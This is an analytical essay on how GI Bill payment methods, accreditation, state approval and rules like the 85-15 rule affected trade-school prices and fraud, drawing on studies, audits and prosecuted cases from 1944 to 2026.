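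In Florida, tuition was about $17,000 at aided schools and $3,500 at unaided ones, but the courses at aided schools were about three times as long. Cellini and Goldin therefore compared courses in the same field, county and year, and adjusted for length, enrolment and, where they had the data, the school's age and whether it belonged to a chain. Their preferred estimate is that aided schools charged 78 percent more for similar full-time certificate courses.

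Aided schools might have charged more because they were better. To check this, Cellini and Goldin compared prices for courses of under 300 hours, which are ineligible for Title IV aid even at schools that qualify. Aided and unaided schools charged about the same for these courses. At aided schools, courses long enough for aid cost about 50 percent more than short ones after the same adjustments, while unaided schools had no such difference. This is the best evidence in the study, because a school's general quality should affect the price of its short courses too.

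They also compared pass rates on Florida's licensing exam for cosmetologists, which averaged 67 percent at aided schools and 63 percent at the others. Adjusting for pass rates barely changed the price gap. But the gap was smaller at schools with high pass rates, and they estimated that it would nearly vanish at a school where everyone passed.

Aided cosmetology courses cost on average $3,903 more than unaided ones. The typical student's federal grants and loan subsidy were worth about $3,690, which covered nearly all of the difference, so students paid roughly the same out of pocket at both kinds of school.

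The study is limited because nobody assigned aid to schools at random, and those that seek it may differ in ways that state records do not show. Cellini and Goldin also could not observe what prices would be without aid, so they cannot say how much of the gap comes from aided schools raising their prices and how much from unaided schools lowering theirs to compete. Not all of the gap is profit. Large for-profit chains spent about 24 percent of their revenue on sales and marketing in 2009, or around $4,000 for each new student. In terms of the formula, a wide margin makes it worth paying to recruit each extra student, so some of the margin goes to advertising, which leaves the taxpayer no better off. The VA's refusal in 1948 to count sales commissions as a cost therefore looks sensible.

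A study of veterans' benefits found a much smaller effect. Congress replaced the state-by-state limits on what the current GI Bill pays private colleges with a single national limit, which raised the maximum in some states and lowered it in others. *Veteran Educators or For-Profiteers?* (Baird, Kofoed and colleagues, 2022) found that only for-profit colleges changed their tuition in response, and that only about 1 percent of the change in benefits passed into prices. Both findings can be right, because Cellini and Goldin compared schools that had federal aid with schools that had none, while Baird and colleagues measured the effect of changing the limit at colleges that already took veterans. A college that raised its tuition to collect more from the VA would usually have had to charge its other students more too. The response was stronger at colleges with more veterans, as one would expect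 if the other students were holding prices down.

### Why colleges charged less than they could have

The VA paid colleges by the same rule, yet colleges drew far fewer complaints. If the payment method raised prices, it should have raised college prices too.

Colleges differed mainly in having many students who paid their own fees. A college could not charge veterans more without charging everyone more, and the others could leave. This protection has a limit. Suppose that only some of the 100 students at the invented school above are veterans, and that nine in ten of the others leave if the price rises to $500. With 20 veterans, raising the price cuts the profit from $10,000 to $8,400. With 50, it increases the profit to $16,500. The school breaks even on the price rise at about 26 veterans. The exact number depends on my assumptions, but a school can have many students who pay their own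 fees and still gain by overcharging.

Two other things therefore probably mattered at colleges with many veterans. A college expected to need fee-paying students again once the veterans had graduated, whereas the owner of a new trade school might expect to close. A nonprofit college also had no owner to keep the surplus. Nonprofits can still want more money, and the modern evidence on them is mixed. Of the studies that Cellini and Goldin review, one found that tuition at four-year colleges did not rise in response to federal tax benefits, and another found that private colleges raised tuition by nearly a dollar for each dollar of grants. The Cato Institute's *Does Federal Aid Drive College Tuition?* argues that the simple model, in which a subsidy raises demand and demand raises price, fits nonprofit colleges badly because they set their own prices.

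Established nonprofit schools sometimes overcharged the VA. Wilbraham Academy, a Massachusetts school founded in the early nineteenth century, billed the VA for a $25 registration fee that it credited to other students on their second-term bills, and for $30 of health insurance that was optional for everyone else. The VA took back $2,563.82 for nearly five years of these fees. When the academy asked Congress for the money, the Court of Claims (1958) advised that the academy had no claim to it. The academy's ordinary day tuition was $475, so a price just under the $500 ceiling did not prove that a school was cheating. The VA could spot the registration fee overcharge because the academy's catalogue, printed for parents who paid their own bills, explained the credit.

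## Approval of a school without supervision of its teaching

The cost data that schools sent the VA after 1948 covered their spending and teaching hours. The VA could not tell from those figures whether graduates of a shoe repair course could repair shoes, and judging that was left to the states. A state approving agency, which decides which schools may enrol veterans at federal expense, can both approve and supervise schools. It approves a school by reading its application and agreeing to admit it, and supervises the school by checking what it teaches once veterans have enrolled.

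Careful approval cannot replace supervision, because the agency decides before most of the teaching happens. It sees a catalogue, a list of instructors and some accounts, usually all written by the applicant. After approval the school can change its course, teachers and size, and its income depends on how many veterans it enrols. Veterans Education Success (2025) told Congress that veterans treat approval as a government "stamp of approval", so approval without supervision can also do harm.

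### State approval and private accreditation

Few states were ready to approve schools in 1944. Many state education departments did not have enough staff for their ordinary duties, let alone the new ones, according to a 1956 staff report for the Bradley Commission quoted by The Century Foundation. Standards for approving schools varied widely, and in some states they were "practically nonexistent". Because veterans could use their benefits anywhere in the country, a lax agency could approve a school that drew students, and their federal benefits, from every other state. Strict inspection saved federal money, not the state's own. The VA could not make up for weak state oversight because the Act forbade it to supervise the schools.

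In 1952 Congress turned to accreditation, the recognition of a school by a private association of schools. Colleges had set up these associations years earlier to review one another voluntarily. The new law required the US commissioner of education to publish a list of associations whose judgement was reliable. State agencies and the VA could then accept an association's judgement of a school instead of making their own. This was cheap, and the government did not have to set standards of teaching itself.

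The commissioner, Earl McGrath, did not have the staff to examine the associations, so he published a list of those already in his office's directory. The list left out several new associations of for-profit trade schools. He reportedly feared that including them would let in diploma mills, which sell degrees without requiring real study. The trade schools' associations joined the list in the late 1950s.

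Terrel Bell, who ran federal education policy under three presidents, later wrote that some accrediting associations had been "creatures of the owners" and had set their rules so that their members would qualify for federal money. Chester Finn, a Reagan appointee, compared accreditation to a private club, competent to choose its members but poorly equipped to police how they handled public money. Neither man counted the bad associations, but the conflict of interest they described is real, because strict standards cost an association's members money if most of them depend on federal aid.

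An accreditor can also be slow to act against a member. By 2016 fourteen state attorneys general were investigating ITT Technical Institute, a large for-profit chain, for deceptive marketing and enrolment practices. Its accreditor formally questioned the chain's integrity and finances only five months before ITT collapsed that September. Veterans Education Success found that ITT could enrol veterans on the GI Bill until it collapsed.

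Congress requires accreditation for other federal student aid but has never required it of trade schools under the GI Bill. A state agency needs only to confirm the accreditation of an accredited course, but for an unaccredited one it must examine the school's catalogue, finances, business licence and course outlines. Approval of a school that no accrediting association has examined therefore depends entirely on the state's review.

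### The Washington Post's twenty fraud cases

The GI Bill that Congress passed in 2008 again paid tuition directly to schools. *How predatory trade schools drained $300 million from the GI Bill* (Whitlock and Tran, 2026) describes the fraud that followed. The Washington Post sued the VA for its records and obtained more than 8,000 pages from 20 fraud investigations, all of which had ended in criminal convictions or civil fines. The government lost more than $300 million in these cases.

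Fifteen of the 20 cases involved unaccredited trade schools. Unaccredited schools of all kinds taught about 59,000 people in 2025. The Post puts this at 6 percent of GI Bill students, but it is 9 percent of the 666,000 people the Post gives as the year's total. Investigators' choices about where to look may explain part of the imbalance. But veterans also complained about unaccredited programmes nearly five times as often as about accredited ones, and the unaccredited schools charged 30 percent more on average.

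The Post found that oversight relied heavily on the schools' honesty. Schools report their own enrolment and tuition figures, and auditors must give notice before they visit. Neither the VA nor the states have to run background checks, and administrators at several trade schools had criminal records that went unnoticed for years. State agencies also have little power over price. The Texas agency told the Post that it had no legal authority to decide what fee was reasonable, whereas in 1949 the VA could set a "fair and reasonable" rate.

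The VA's press secretary replied that the $300 million was "less than 0.3 percent" of the department's education spending over roughly a decade. He also blamed state officials, who he said had looked the other way. The percentage is right, since the VA spends about $11 billion a year on the GI Bill. But the $300 million includes only schools that investigators caught and that then lost or settled a case, and almost all of them had broken the rules for years before they were caught. Between 2020 and 2024, the VA's inspector general, an independent office that audits the department and investigates fraud, referred 47 education cases to the Justice Department.

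Some students also had no reason to complain, because they were paid to attend. Blue Star Learning, a computer school in San Diego, took $29 million in fraudulent payments while more than 1,100 veterans attended. *Veterans in this GI Bill scam played along* (Whitlock and Tran, 2026) found that most of them had enrolled to collect a housing allowance of about $3,000 a month. Prosecutors rarely pursued such students.

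Current and former VA officials told the Post they suspected that the investigated cases were a tiny share of the fraud. This is an informed guess, and nobody seems to have measured the true total. The $300 million may overstate the harm, because it appears to include all the tuition some schools collected, even for veterans who learned something useful. A VA leader said that many of the cases are a decade old and that the department has dealt with them, according to the American Legion's *VA, state approving agencies set sights on GI Bill fraud* (2026). But if cases take that long to finish, the count will not include schools that are cheating now.

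### StoneMakers Academy

David Montoya opened StoneMakers Academy in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2010 to teach contractors his technique for moulding cement into imitation boulders. He had convictions for tax evasion, as well as debts and tax liens going back to the 1980s, and had spent four years in jail in New Mexico. In 2012 the school won approval to enrol veterans, and it charged the VA $18,500 a student for an eight-day course.

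Michael Nguyen, an Army veteran, took the course in Florida in 2016. He told the Post he had ignored the price and assumed the school "must be legit" because the VA was paying. On the first day, Montoya tried to show how hard his material was, but the sample cracked. The students spent the remaining days working unpaid on building sites. Nguyen complained to the VA and said nobody replied.

The VA and the state had known from the start what the school taught and how much it charged. The investigation began only in July 2017, after a VA employee told the inspector general that the school might be falsifying its accounts. By then the VA had paid about $15 million for nearly 1,000 veterans. A whistleblower at the school told agents that virtually all the students were veterans. This broke the 85-15 rule, which lets veterans on federal benefits fill at most 85 percent of the places in a course.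 Montoya and Rhonda Simpson, a lawyer and the school's vice president, had altered spreadsheets and forged enrolment contracts to hide both this and the fact that veterans paid far more than civilians.

The school closed in 2018, after the VA had paid it $17.8 million. Montoya and Simpson pleaded guilty in May 2024 to conspiring to make false statements. Prosecutors asked for probation, arguing that there had been no fraud because the courses had taken place as advertised. The judge called that "extremely generous" and gave each of them a year of home detention and three years of probation. Each also had to repay $200,000, together about 2 percent of what the VA had paid.

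The approval rules covered little. Prosecutors argued that Montoya and Simpson had committed a crime by lying about who was in the classroom and what the other students paid. Charging $18,500 for an eight-day course in making fake rocks broke no rule on price or length, because the VA limits annual tuition but sets no minimum course length. After the Post's articles, Senator Shaheen's office wrote to the VA that much of the fraud should have been obvious at first glance, given courses that cost thousands of dollars and lasted less than a week. The price and length were plain to see, but the state agency had no clear power to refuse a school because of them.

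### Retail Ready Career Center

Jonathan Davis's school near Dallas collected $72 million from the VA in three years, nearly a quarter of all the losses the Post counted. More than 3,500 veterans took its six-week course in heating and air-conditioning repair. The case is unusually well documented because Veterans Education Success obtained 714 pages of the Texas agency's correspondence and published its findings in *Results of Our Review of the Texas SAA's Correspondence* (2025). The file is incomplete, and many of the complaints in it come from former employees and students whose claims no court has tested, but the agency's own actions are easier to establish.

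Texas turned Davis down twice, in 2011 and 2012, under the two-year rule, which requires a course to have run for two years before veterans may enrol with benefits. The two-year period had started in November 2011, when another state body exempted his company's short courses from regulation. That body wrote that it had not approved the teachers, classrooms or curriculum and had not visited the school.

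When Davis applied again, he listed 24 people who had supposedly taken two- or three-day classes. It is unclear whether anyone checked that they existed. On 7 August 2014, the day the agency told Davis it had approved the school, a staff member realised that the list did not go back far enough. She asked him for the name of one more student who had been attending on 4 August, and ended her message "waiting with my fingers crossed". Davis sent the name of someone who had finished on 3 August.

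The agency also accepted a balance sheet that Davis had prepared himself, and did not object when he admitted that he was the only instructor. According to trial testimony and court filings, nobody checked his criminal record or independently examined his finances. Davis was about $1 million in debt, faced a felony charge over a bounced $25,000 cheque, and had no electricity or running water in his flat.

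The school charged $18,810 for the six weeks, just under the $19,198 that was then the limit for a full year at a private school. Veterans therefore used up roughly a year of benefits on the course. Many prices in 1947 had also been just under the limit.

The school then grew far beyond what the agency had approved. The agency first allowed 25 students a class, later raised this to 84, and in June 2016 raised it to 848, apparently based on the school's own calculation of its floor space. A handwritten note from the following March suggests that the limit should have been 477. On the day the agency approved the increase, a staff member inspected the building, described it as "neat, clean, and more than adequate", and answered one of about 40 questions on the inspection form.

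Six veterans complained to the VA in 2016. They wrote that the school lied about its accreditation, that the classes were disorganised and taught them almost nothing, and that every student was a veteran. The state agency did not receive the complaints until 22 September 2017, four days before it withdrew the school's approval.

The agency eventually acted. In early 2017 one of its employees seems to have posed as a customer and learned that the school accepted only veterans on the most generous version of the GI Bill. The agency found that just three of the 1,975 veterans who enrolled in 2016 had used any other benefit. A former employee told the agency that heating and air-conditioning companies were also paying the school $18,000 for each veteran, so it was paid twice for the same student. In April the agency referred the case to the inspector general, and on 7 June it stopped new enrolments.

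The next day its auditors came to check the school's records and found no deficiencies. They did not interview students or watch classes. The inspector general's agents searched the school on 20 September, and it closed a week later. The agency fired the employee who oversaw the school for accepting a gift from the school and then denying it. Congress had banned such gifts in 1952 because schools had been bribing state officials under the original GI Bill.

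In 2021 a jury convicted Davis of 11 counts of wire fraud and money laundering. A judge sentenced him to nearly 20 years in prison and ordered him to repay $65 million. The verdict rested on lies in his approval application about the school's finances and its two years of operation. The quality of the training was more disputed. One former student testified that poor training had cost him three jobs, while another said the school had launched his successful career at $22 an hour. Davis told the Post that the fee also paid for flights, lodging, meals and help with finding work. His lawyers correctly said that the state and the VA had approved the price.

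### The 2018 audit

Texas and New Hampshire might have had unusually careless agencies. The VA Office of Inspector General's *VA's Oversight of State Approving Agency Program Monitoring* (2018) is the best evidence on whether they were unusual, because its auditors did not start from suspicious schools. They picked seven of the 51 state agencies at random, then ten schools from each, then up to five programmes at each school, for a total of 175 programmes. Neither Texas nor New Hampshire was in the sample.

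The auditors found faults in 35 of the 175 programmes, and six of the seven agencies had at least one faulty programme. They found no adequate review or records behind the approval of five programmes. Eleven had changed without the state being told promptly, and 21 belonged to schools whose advertising looked deceptive. (Two programmes had two faults each.) A Mississippi beauty college, for example, claimed that salon professionals could average up to $50,000 a year, when the federal estimate was about $23,700. Other faults were minor, such as a school claiming approval from the VA when the state had given it. VA staff had reviewed all the approvals and caught none of these faults.

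The rate of 35 in 175 does not apply to the whole country, because the auditors drew 50 of their 70 schools from the for-profit sector. The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the VA that pays the schools, called the sample biased. The auditors replied that they had corrected for this by weighting each school by its chance of selection, the standard remedy. After weighting, they estimated that about 5 percent of programmes and 13 percent of schools had faults.

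The audit's best-known figure is the $2.3 billion in "improper payments" that it expected over the next five years. Under federal rules an improper payment includes any that an agency cannot document, so the term covers far more than fraud. The auditors calculated the figure in three steps:

1. They projected the faulty payments in the sample to the whole programme and got $416.5 million a year. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from $26 million to $807 million, because one truck-driving course that New York had wrongly treated as accredited made up more than half of the $1.54 million in faulty payments.
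2. To get a steadier number, they multiplied an estimated error rate of 12 percent by the average payment, which gave $585 million a year, with an interval of $390 million to $780 million.
3. They multiplied $585 million by five and subtracted $668 million that an earlier audit might already have counted.

This total does not fit the audit's estimate that 11,200 students attended the faulty programmes. Divided among them, $585 million is about $52,000 each in a single year, when the most the VA would normally pay a private school was about $21,000. Even the lowest amount and the highest number of students within the auditors' margins of error give over $22,000 each. The average in the sample was about $6,700, which for 11,200 students would come to about $75 million a year. At least one of the estimates must be badly wrong, so the $2.3 billion is an unreliable measure of how much money was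 at risk.

The findings about how the agencies worked do not depend on that projection. The VA rated the agencies on how quickly they approved schools and how many compliance surveys they completed, and rated all seven satisfactory. These surveys mainly check whether the VA has paid the right amount for each student. In January 2011 Congress let the VA assign them to the states, and this moved the agencies from judging quality to checking payments, according to Veterans Education Success' *Overemphasis on Payment Accuracy Impedes More Effective SAA Oversight of Schools* (2019). At the same time the VA dropped a requirement that agencies visit at least 80 percent of their schools every year to check that they still met the conditions of approval. The agencies say the surveys leave them no time for such visits.

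The VA said it could do little about the states, because federal law still forbids it to supervise or control them, as the 1944 Act did. The inspector general replied that the VA pays the state agencies under contract and could write better checks into those contracts. The VA had already declined to renew its contracts with Hawaii and Vermont. The inspector general's argument is stronger, but the VA's complaint about resources was also fair. From 2006, Congress limited the contracts for all the agencies together to $19 million a year, or about $230 for each of the roughly 82,200 programmes they oversaw. Those programmes received almost $5 billion in tuition.

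In 2026 the VA began giving schools a fraud risk score, based on signs such as rapid growth in enrolment, rising tuition, complaints and low completion rates. Retail Ready would have shown at least two of these signs in 2016, when its permitted enrolment rose tenfold and six veterans complained.

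## The safeguards Congress tried: outside customers, waiting periods, payment through the veteran

Inspections and risk scores depend on an official noticing a bad school and acting on it. Between 1948 and 1974 Congress also tried rules that depended less on officials. These required a school to have been open for some time, to have students who were spending their own money, or to show that its graduates had found work. Congress also changed who received the tuition money. Most of these rules replaced a judgement about teaching with something a clerk could check, and many schools found ways to pass the check.

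### The ban on hobby courses

Congress first restricted courses that veterans took for fun, such as the dancing classes that had drawn complaints in the press. *The 85-15 Rule and Related GI Bill Safeguards* (Veterans Education Success, 2019) dates this to 1949. But a 1950 law (U.S. Congress, 1950) required the VA to refuse any recreational course that a veteran had chosen or begun on or after 1 July 1948, so 1948 is the better date.

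The 1950 law listed the suspect subjects: dancing, photography, gliding, bartending, music, public speaking, "personality development", and sports from horse riding to bowling. A veteran could still take one by showing that it would be useful in his present or intended work. For a course not on the list, his sworn statement was enough if two disinterested people supported it. The same rule applied to flying lessons, unless the VA had substantial evidence against his claim. In 1952 Congress removed the exception for dancing, bartending and personality development but kept it for the rest.

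A list of subjects cannot separate students who take photography as a hobby from those who take it to learn a trade. Only the student knows his purpose, and he may misstate it to get the course. GAO (1976) reviewed one course at each of 13 schools. At one school, 177 of the 364 graduates who answered a survey said they had enrolled for recreation or personal enrichment. GAO then telephoned 44 graduates who had given a different answer, and 19 of them said they had also enrolled for those reasons. The VA's questionnaire had encouraged wrong answers by labelling the recreational option "not under the G.I. Bill". The regional VA office had held the results for eight months without asking the school to explain them. GAO did not choose the schools at random, so its findings do not show how common such courses were.

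### Waiting periods

The next rule required the VA to refuse a veteran who wanted to enrol at a school that had been open for less than a year. An owner who wanted only federal money would have to survive for a year on students who paid for themselves, and most such owners presumably would not bother. Some histories date the rule to 1950, but the U.S. Supreme Court later traced it to the law of August 1949, and the 1950 Act restated it.

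Public schools were exempt. Established schools could also add courses without waiting, unless a new course completely departed from what they had taught before. A state could also ask the VA to admit a new school that its veterans needed.

The rule came too late to do much. Most of the for-profit schools on the 1950 approved lists had opened since 1944, and any that had opened by the summer of 1948 already met the requirement when it became law. The rule kept out new schools and so protected the existing ones, good and bad, from competition.

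The *Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1952* lengthened the wait to two years and applied it to each course. A House committee wrote that the two-year rule would have saved considerable money if it had been in force after the Second World War. It probably would have, but it would also have shut out nearly every new school in 1945 and 1946, when the existing schools had too few places. A waiting period does the most harm when a programme is new and short of places, which is also when fly-by-night providers have the most to gain.

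Schools avoided the two-year wait by relying on the age of an established institution. By the mid-1970s colleges were opening branches far from their main campuses and enrolling veterans there at once. In some cases a for-profit firm designed the courses and a nonprofit college offered them under its own name. In others the firm recruited veterans for a percentage of the tuition. A Senate committee called the growth in branches "spectacular", and in 1976 Congress extended the two-year rule to private schools' branches beyond normal commuting distance from the main campus.

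Congress then loosened the rule. In 1977 it let the VA grant waivers, and in 1996 it went back to counting the age of the school instead of the course. A two-year-old trade school could then create a course for veterans and fill it immediately. Schools could also lie to pass this simpler test, as the Texas heating school did when it won approval with a list of supposed past students.

### The 85-15 rule

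The number of students paying their own way shows whether people still choose to pay for a school's courses, which its age cannot show. The 1950 Act already treated a low number as a warning sign. A for-profit school with fewer than 25 students paying their own tuition, or fewer than a quarter of its enrolment if that was more, had to file a detailed application covering its curriculum, instructors, equipment and maximum class size. The state then had to compare its courses with similar ones elsewhere. For-profit schools could not add places for an occupation that the state considered crowded and already well supplied with training. These rules still relied on the state agencies, many of which were short of staff.

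Under the 85-15 rule of 1952, the VA could not approve any more veterans for a course once the VA or the school itself was paying all or part of the tuition for more than 85 percent of the students in it. Counting the school's own help stopped an owner from meeting the limit by giving out free places. At first the rule covered only unaccredited courses below college level at private schools. A Senate committee later explained that the rule was meant to ensure that some people other than veterans found the course "worthwhile and valuable" at the price the school was asking.

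In a course with 20 places, at most 17 students (85 percent) can be veterans, so the owner needs three others to fill it. Suppose, as with the invented school earlier, he spends $200 on each student and a fair fee is $300. If he raises the fee to $500, two of the three other students leave.

| What the owner does | Veterans | Other students | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges everyone $300 | 17 | 3 | $2,000 |
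| Charges everyone $500, with no 85-15 rule | 17 | 1 | $5,400 |
| Charges everyone $500, under the 85-15 rule | 5 | 1 | $1,800 |
| Charges veterans $500 and secretly lets the others in free | 17 | 3 | $4,500 |

The rule makes overcharging unprofitable here because each outside student makes room for five or six veterans. When the higher price drives away two of the three outsiders, the school also loses twelve veterans. It can keep only five, because a sixth would make veterans 86 percent of the class, which is over the limit. The school therefore has to price its course almost as if every student were paying their own way.

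This depends on the outsiders being sensitive to price. If the owner charged $500 and only one of the three left, the other two would still let the school enroll 11 veterans, and the owner would earn $3,900, nearly twice the honest profit. The bigger weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that the owner has a strong reason to fake the outside customers, because overcharging 17 veterans easily covers the cost of three free places.

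### The New Hampshire lawn-care school

NTI Organic Lawn Care Institute taught veterans to grow grass in a course lasting at most five days. Whitlock and Tran found that it typically billed the VA $14,900 per veteran, more than three times what it charged civilians. The VA paid the school more than $2 million before an investigation began and the school closed.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Debra Kelly Agrees to Pay $200,000 to Resolve False Claims Act Violations*, veterans had filled more than 85 percent of the school's places from at least 2018, and the school had given other students discounts. Kelly, its vice president, nevertheless certified to the VA that it was complying with the 85-15 rule. VA auditors reviewed the school, but prosecutors alleged that she gave them false information and concealed both the enrolment and the discounts.

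Kelly certified more than $1.2 million in benefits in 2018 and 2019, which would cover about 80 veterans at the usual price. She agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the government's allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money paid on false claims. The settlement was about a sixth of what she had certified and less than a tenth of what the VA had paid the school. In a September 2026 letter published by Senator Shaheen's office, members of Congress complained to the attorney general about settlements worth a fraction of what schools had taken.

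At these prices, a school could fake compliance with the rule very cheaply. A class of 20 with 17 veterans would bring in $253,300 from the VA. If the school let three civilians in free and paid each of them $300 to attend, the payments would total $900, less than half of one percent of that income. The veterans would have no way of knowing about the arrangement, and the civilians would have no reason to complain.

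To catch this, a state auditor would have to visit the class, or get contact details for all the students and call them. State officials told Veterans Education Success that they rarely verify what schools report about enrolment. Checking what the civilians had paid would be more useful than counting them. The lawn-care school's price for civilians was less than a third of what it charged the VA.

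Other schools allegedly filled the 15 percent in other ways. In a settlement with a community college in Kansas, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that its helicopter programme had counted people taking a single online class as full-time students. A student veteran had brought the case as a whistleblower. The Department's *New Horizons Computer Learning Center In Jacksonville And Owner Resolve GI Bill* reports that the owner of a computer school in Florida agreed to pay $500,000 over several allegations, including false certification on veteran enrolment. These are only the cases prosecutors pursued, so they do not show how many schools cheat. State officials said enforcers had essentially ignored the rule until about 2015, when the cost of helicopter training became a scandal. The VA had been paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for each student.

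### Payment to the veteran

Teague's committee had concluded that paying schools directly encouraged abuse, so the 1952 Act paid the veteran. A full-time student received $110 a month, or $135 with one dependant and $160 with two or more. This single sum had to cover living costs, tuition, books and equipment. The school and the veteran each had to certify that the veteran was attending.

A veteran received the same amount whatever the school charged, so one who chose a cheaper course kept the difference. When an owner raised his fee, his students now had less money left for rent.

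Private colleges objected, with some justification, that a flat payment favoured public ones. A single veteran received $110 a month, or $990 over a nine-month year. If his college charged $500, he had about $54 a month left to live on, while at a public college with no tuition he had the whole $110. Under the 1944 law the VA would have paid the $500 and also given him $75 a month. A flat payment discourages schools from overcharging, but it also discourages students from paying more for a better course.

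Veterans Education Success repeats a claim from The Century Foundation's history of for-profit colleges that the changes of 1952 curtailed the growth of for-profit schools "almost overnight". The timing makes it unlikely that the new payment method had this effect. The Act became law on 16 July 1952 and covered people who had served since June 1950. Veterans of the Second World War stayed under the old law, and the VA went on paying their schools directly. Most of them had to start their courses by July 1951, so the schools had lost their main source of new students a year before the new law passed.

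The Korean War programme was also much smaller. It trained about 2.39 million people by the VA's final count, compared with 7.8 million under the 1944 Act. The number attending schools below college level fell from 3.48 million to 860,000. If the same share had chosen such schools, the number would still have fallen to about 1.07 million, so the programme's smaller size accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the drop.

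The remaining tenth may reflect the new rules, but it may also reflect a change in the veterans, who were far more likely than their predecessors to go to college. These figures combine public and for-profit schools, and the for-profit share may have fallen further. Even then, it would be hard to tell which rule was responsible, because the same Act introduced the 85-15 rule, the two-year rule and the new payment method.

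The rules seem to have reduced abuse. The Century Foundation calls the 1950s and 1960s relatively free of scandal, and in 1971 the head of the VA wrote that most of the earlier abuses had gone. But scandals returned in the next few years while payment through the veteran was still in force, so those years were a better test of that safeguard.

### Correspondence schools

The 1952 Act made an exception for correspondence courses. It based the allowance for these on the price the school charged other students, so a veteran who picked a cheap course had no money left over. The GI Bill of 1966, which covered Vietnam veterans, kept this approach. Every three months the VA repaid students for the lessons they had completed, and each $175 used up one month of their benefits. Students on active duty could also enrol, and anyone could study while working full time.

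About 519,000 people had signed up for correspondence courses by June 1971. GAO's *Most Veterans Not Completing Correspondence Courses* reported in 1972 that about 75 percent of the 212,000 who had stopped receiving payments by the middle of 1970 had not finished. In commercial art, only 4 percent had finished. GAO also surveyed the dropouts, which the Bradley Commission had not done with the trade-school students of the 1940s. Of those who replied, only 6 percent had achieved what they enrolled for and another 27 percent had partly achieved it, so it is unlikely that many had left because they had already learned enough.

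Paying the student did not protect him, because he had usually signed a contract with the school. GAO estimated that 134,000 dropouts had paid $24 million for lessons they never completed, an average of about $180 each. The correspondence schools' accrediting body accepted refund terms under which a student who left a $625 course after six months could owe the whole fee. By law, unaccredited schools could charge only for the part of the course a student had finished, but about 88 percent of the students had enrolled in accredited courses.

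Most of these students knew little about the courses they were buying. Only about 1 percent had received VA guidance before enrolling. When GAO asked dropouts what they would have done had they known the completion rates, 57 percent said they would have considered another form of education. Students who care about price still can't choose well if they know nothing about a course's quality, and the VA did not collect completion rates for each subject.

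In 1972 Congress required veterans to pay 10 percent of the cost of correspondence courses. Enrolment rose anyway, from 212,000 in the 1972 fiscal year to 334,000 in the next. The 10 percent share was apparently too small to deter veterans, or salesmen persuaded them to enrol despite it.

By then the 85-15 rule was also weakening, because many civilians were using public money too. The government began guaranteeing loans for trade-school students in 1965, and in 1968 Congress merged that small programme with the much larger one for college students. One recruiter called the loans "a salesman's dream". A civilian with a guaranteed loan still counted as an outside customer, even though he was not spending his own money when he enrolled.

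Commercial Trades Institute, a correspondence school, had one student with a federal loan in 1970 and 50,906 in 1973. Advance Schools, another correspondence school, opened in October 1970 and relied heavily on federal loans and GI Bill money. It had more than 80,000 students at its peak and went bankrupt in April 1975 with over $100 million in guaranteed loans outstanding.

### The job-placement test

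In 1974 Congress barred the VA from paying for a vocational course unless at least half of the people who had completed it in the previous two years, and were available for work, had found jobs in the occupation it taught. The same law banned courses from schools that advertised deceptively, but two years later GAO found that neither the VA nor the state agencies were systematically collecting schools' advertisements.

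The VA left the job survey to the schools. Each school sent its graduates a questionnaire, added up the answers and reported the result to the state agency. All 13 courses in GAO's 1976 review had passed the test, but several of the schools had run the survey badly. One had questioned 51 people when it should have questioned 85. Another had chosen which graduates to survey by the date of their last payment instead of the date they finished the course. In one region, GAO checked 175 reports that had been through the state agency and found errors in 80. A state official said his agency had received no extra staff to handle the added work of the surveys.

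*GI Bill Benefits For Flight And Correspondence Training Should Be Discontinued* (1979), a GAO report, documented a more basic defect in the test. The test excluded everyone who dropped out, as well as graduates who did not answer, could not be found, had gone on to further study or were unwilling to move for work. At the 62 correspondence schools GAO examined, 159,242 people had started courses and 11,402 of them, about 7 percent, were counted. The standard required half of those counted to have found a related job, so the schools together could have met it with 5,701 such graduates, fewer than four in every hundred people who started. A school would have improved its score by pushing out its weakest students before the end.

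GAO also used tax records, which the schools could not influence. It gave the tax authorities the names of 1,000 veterans who had completed flight training or one of six correspondence courses, and received a count of the occupations on their 1977 tax returns. Only 16 percent of the flight students and 34 percent of the correspondence students were working full-time in a job directly related to their training. About nine in ten reports from both kinds of school, based on the schools' own surveys, had shown more than half of graduates in related work.

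One reason for the gap was that the surveys counted part-time jobs. VA auditors who telephoned veterans from a photography course found that 31 percent had full-time work related to it and another 38 percent had only part-time work, for a total of 69 percent, which was comfortably enough to pass. The surveys also covered all graduates, while GAO looked only at veterans, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A one-word occupation on a tax return can also mislead. But GAO had a second check for the pilots, and it showed that fewer than half of the flight-trained veterans held the medical certificate that the law requires for paid flying.

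GAO recommended ending GI Bill payments for both kinds of training. If Congress kept the payments, GAO suggested adding a minimum completion rate and counting only veterans whose new occupation was their main source of income. Both changes would have made the test harder to pass by leaving people out, but neither would have changed who did the counting.

### Cleland v. National College of Business

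Congress strengthened the 85-15 rule in the same years. It extended the rule to accredited trade courses in 1974 and to college degrees in 1976. The 1976 Act also counted federal grants, which had been treated as private money, toward the 85 percent limit, but it left out federal loans. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota explained in *Francis v. Cleland* (1977) that at least 15 percent of students now had to be paying from their own resources, their parents' or some other source that was neither the school nor the federal government.

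The National College of Business, a for-profit college with branches in several states, brought the challenge before that court. Veterans made up 85 percent or more of the students in most of its courses, so it stood to lose a great deal. The district court held both the 85-15 rule and the two-year rule unconstitutional. It accepted that they were a rational response to abuse but objected that they were imprecise, since some good courses would fail them. The college also argued that the rules discriminated against veterans, because Congress had not imposed them on students with other federal aid.

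The Supreme Court reversed the decision in March 1978 without hearing oral argument. The Court reasoned that Congress needs a rational basis for the conditions it attaches to the money it gives out, but does not have to draw them precisely. Congress could reasonably conclude from thirty years of experience that established courses with many unsubsidised students were more likely to be good. It could also act against abuse in one programme before turning to others. The justices acknowledged that some veterans lived far from any qualifying school and might lose their benefits in practice, but did not think this was a reason to override Congress. Justice Thurgood Marshall would have heard the case in full.

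The Court ruled that Congress could use such rules, but it did not need evidence that they worked, so the ruling does not show that they did. The district court's objection that the rules excluded good courses failed as law. It was still a sound objection to the policy, although nobody in the case had measured how many good courses were excluded.

### How the rules weakened

Congress had already begun to undo the 1976 changes by the time the Court ruled. In 1977 it suspended the requirement to count other federal aid until the VA studied the question. According to Veterans Education Success, the government never put federal grants back into the count. A school could again meet the 85-15 rule by enrolling civilians whose fees the federal government paid.

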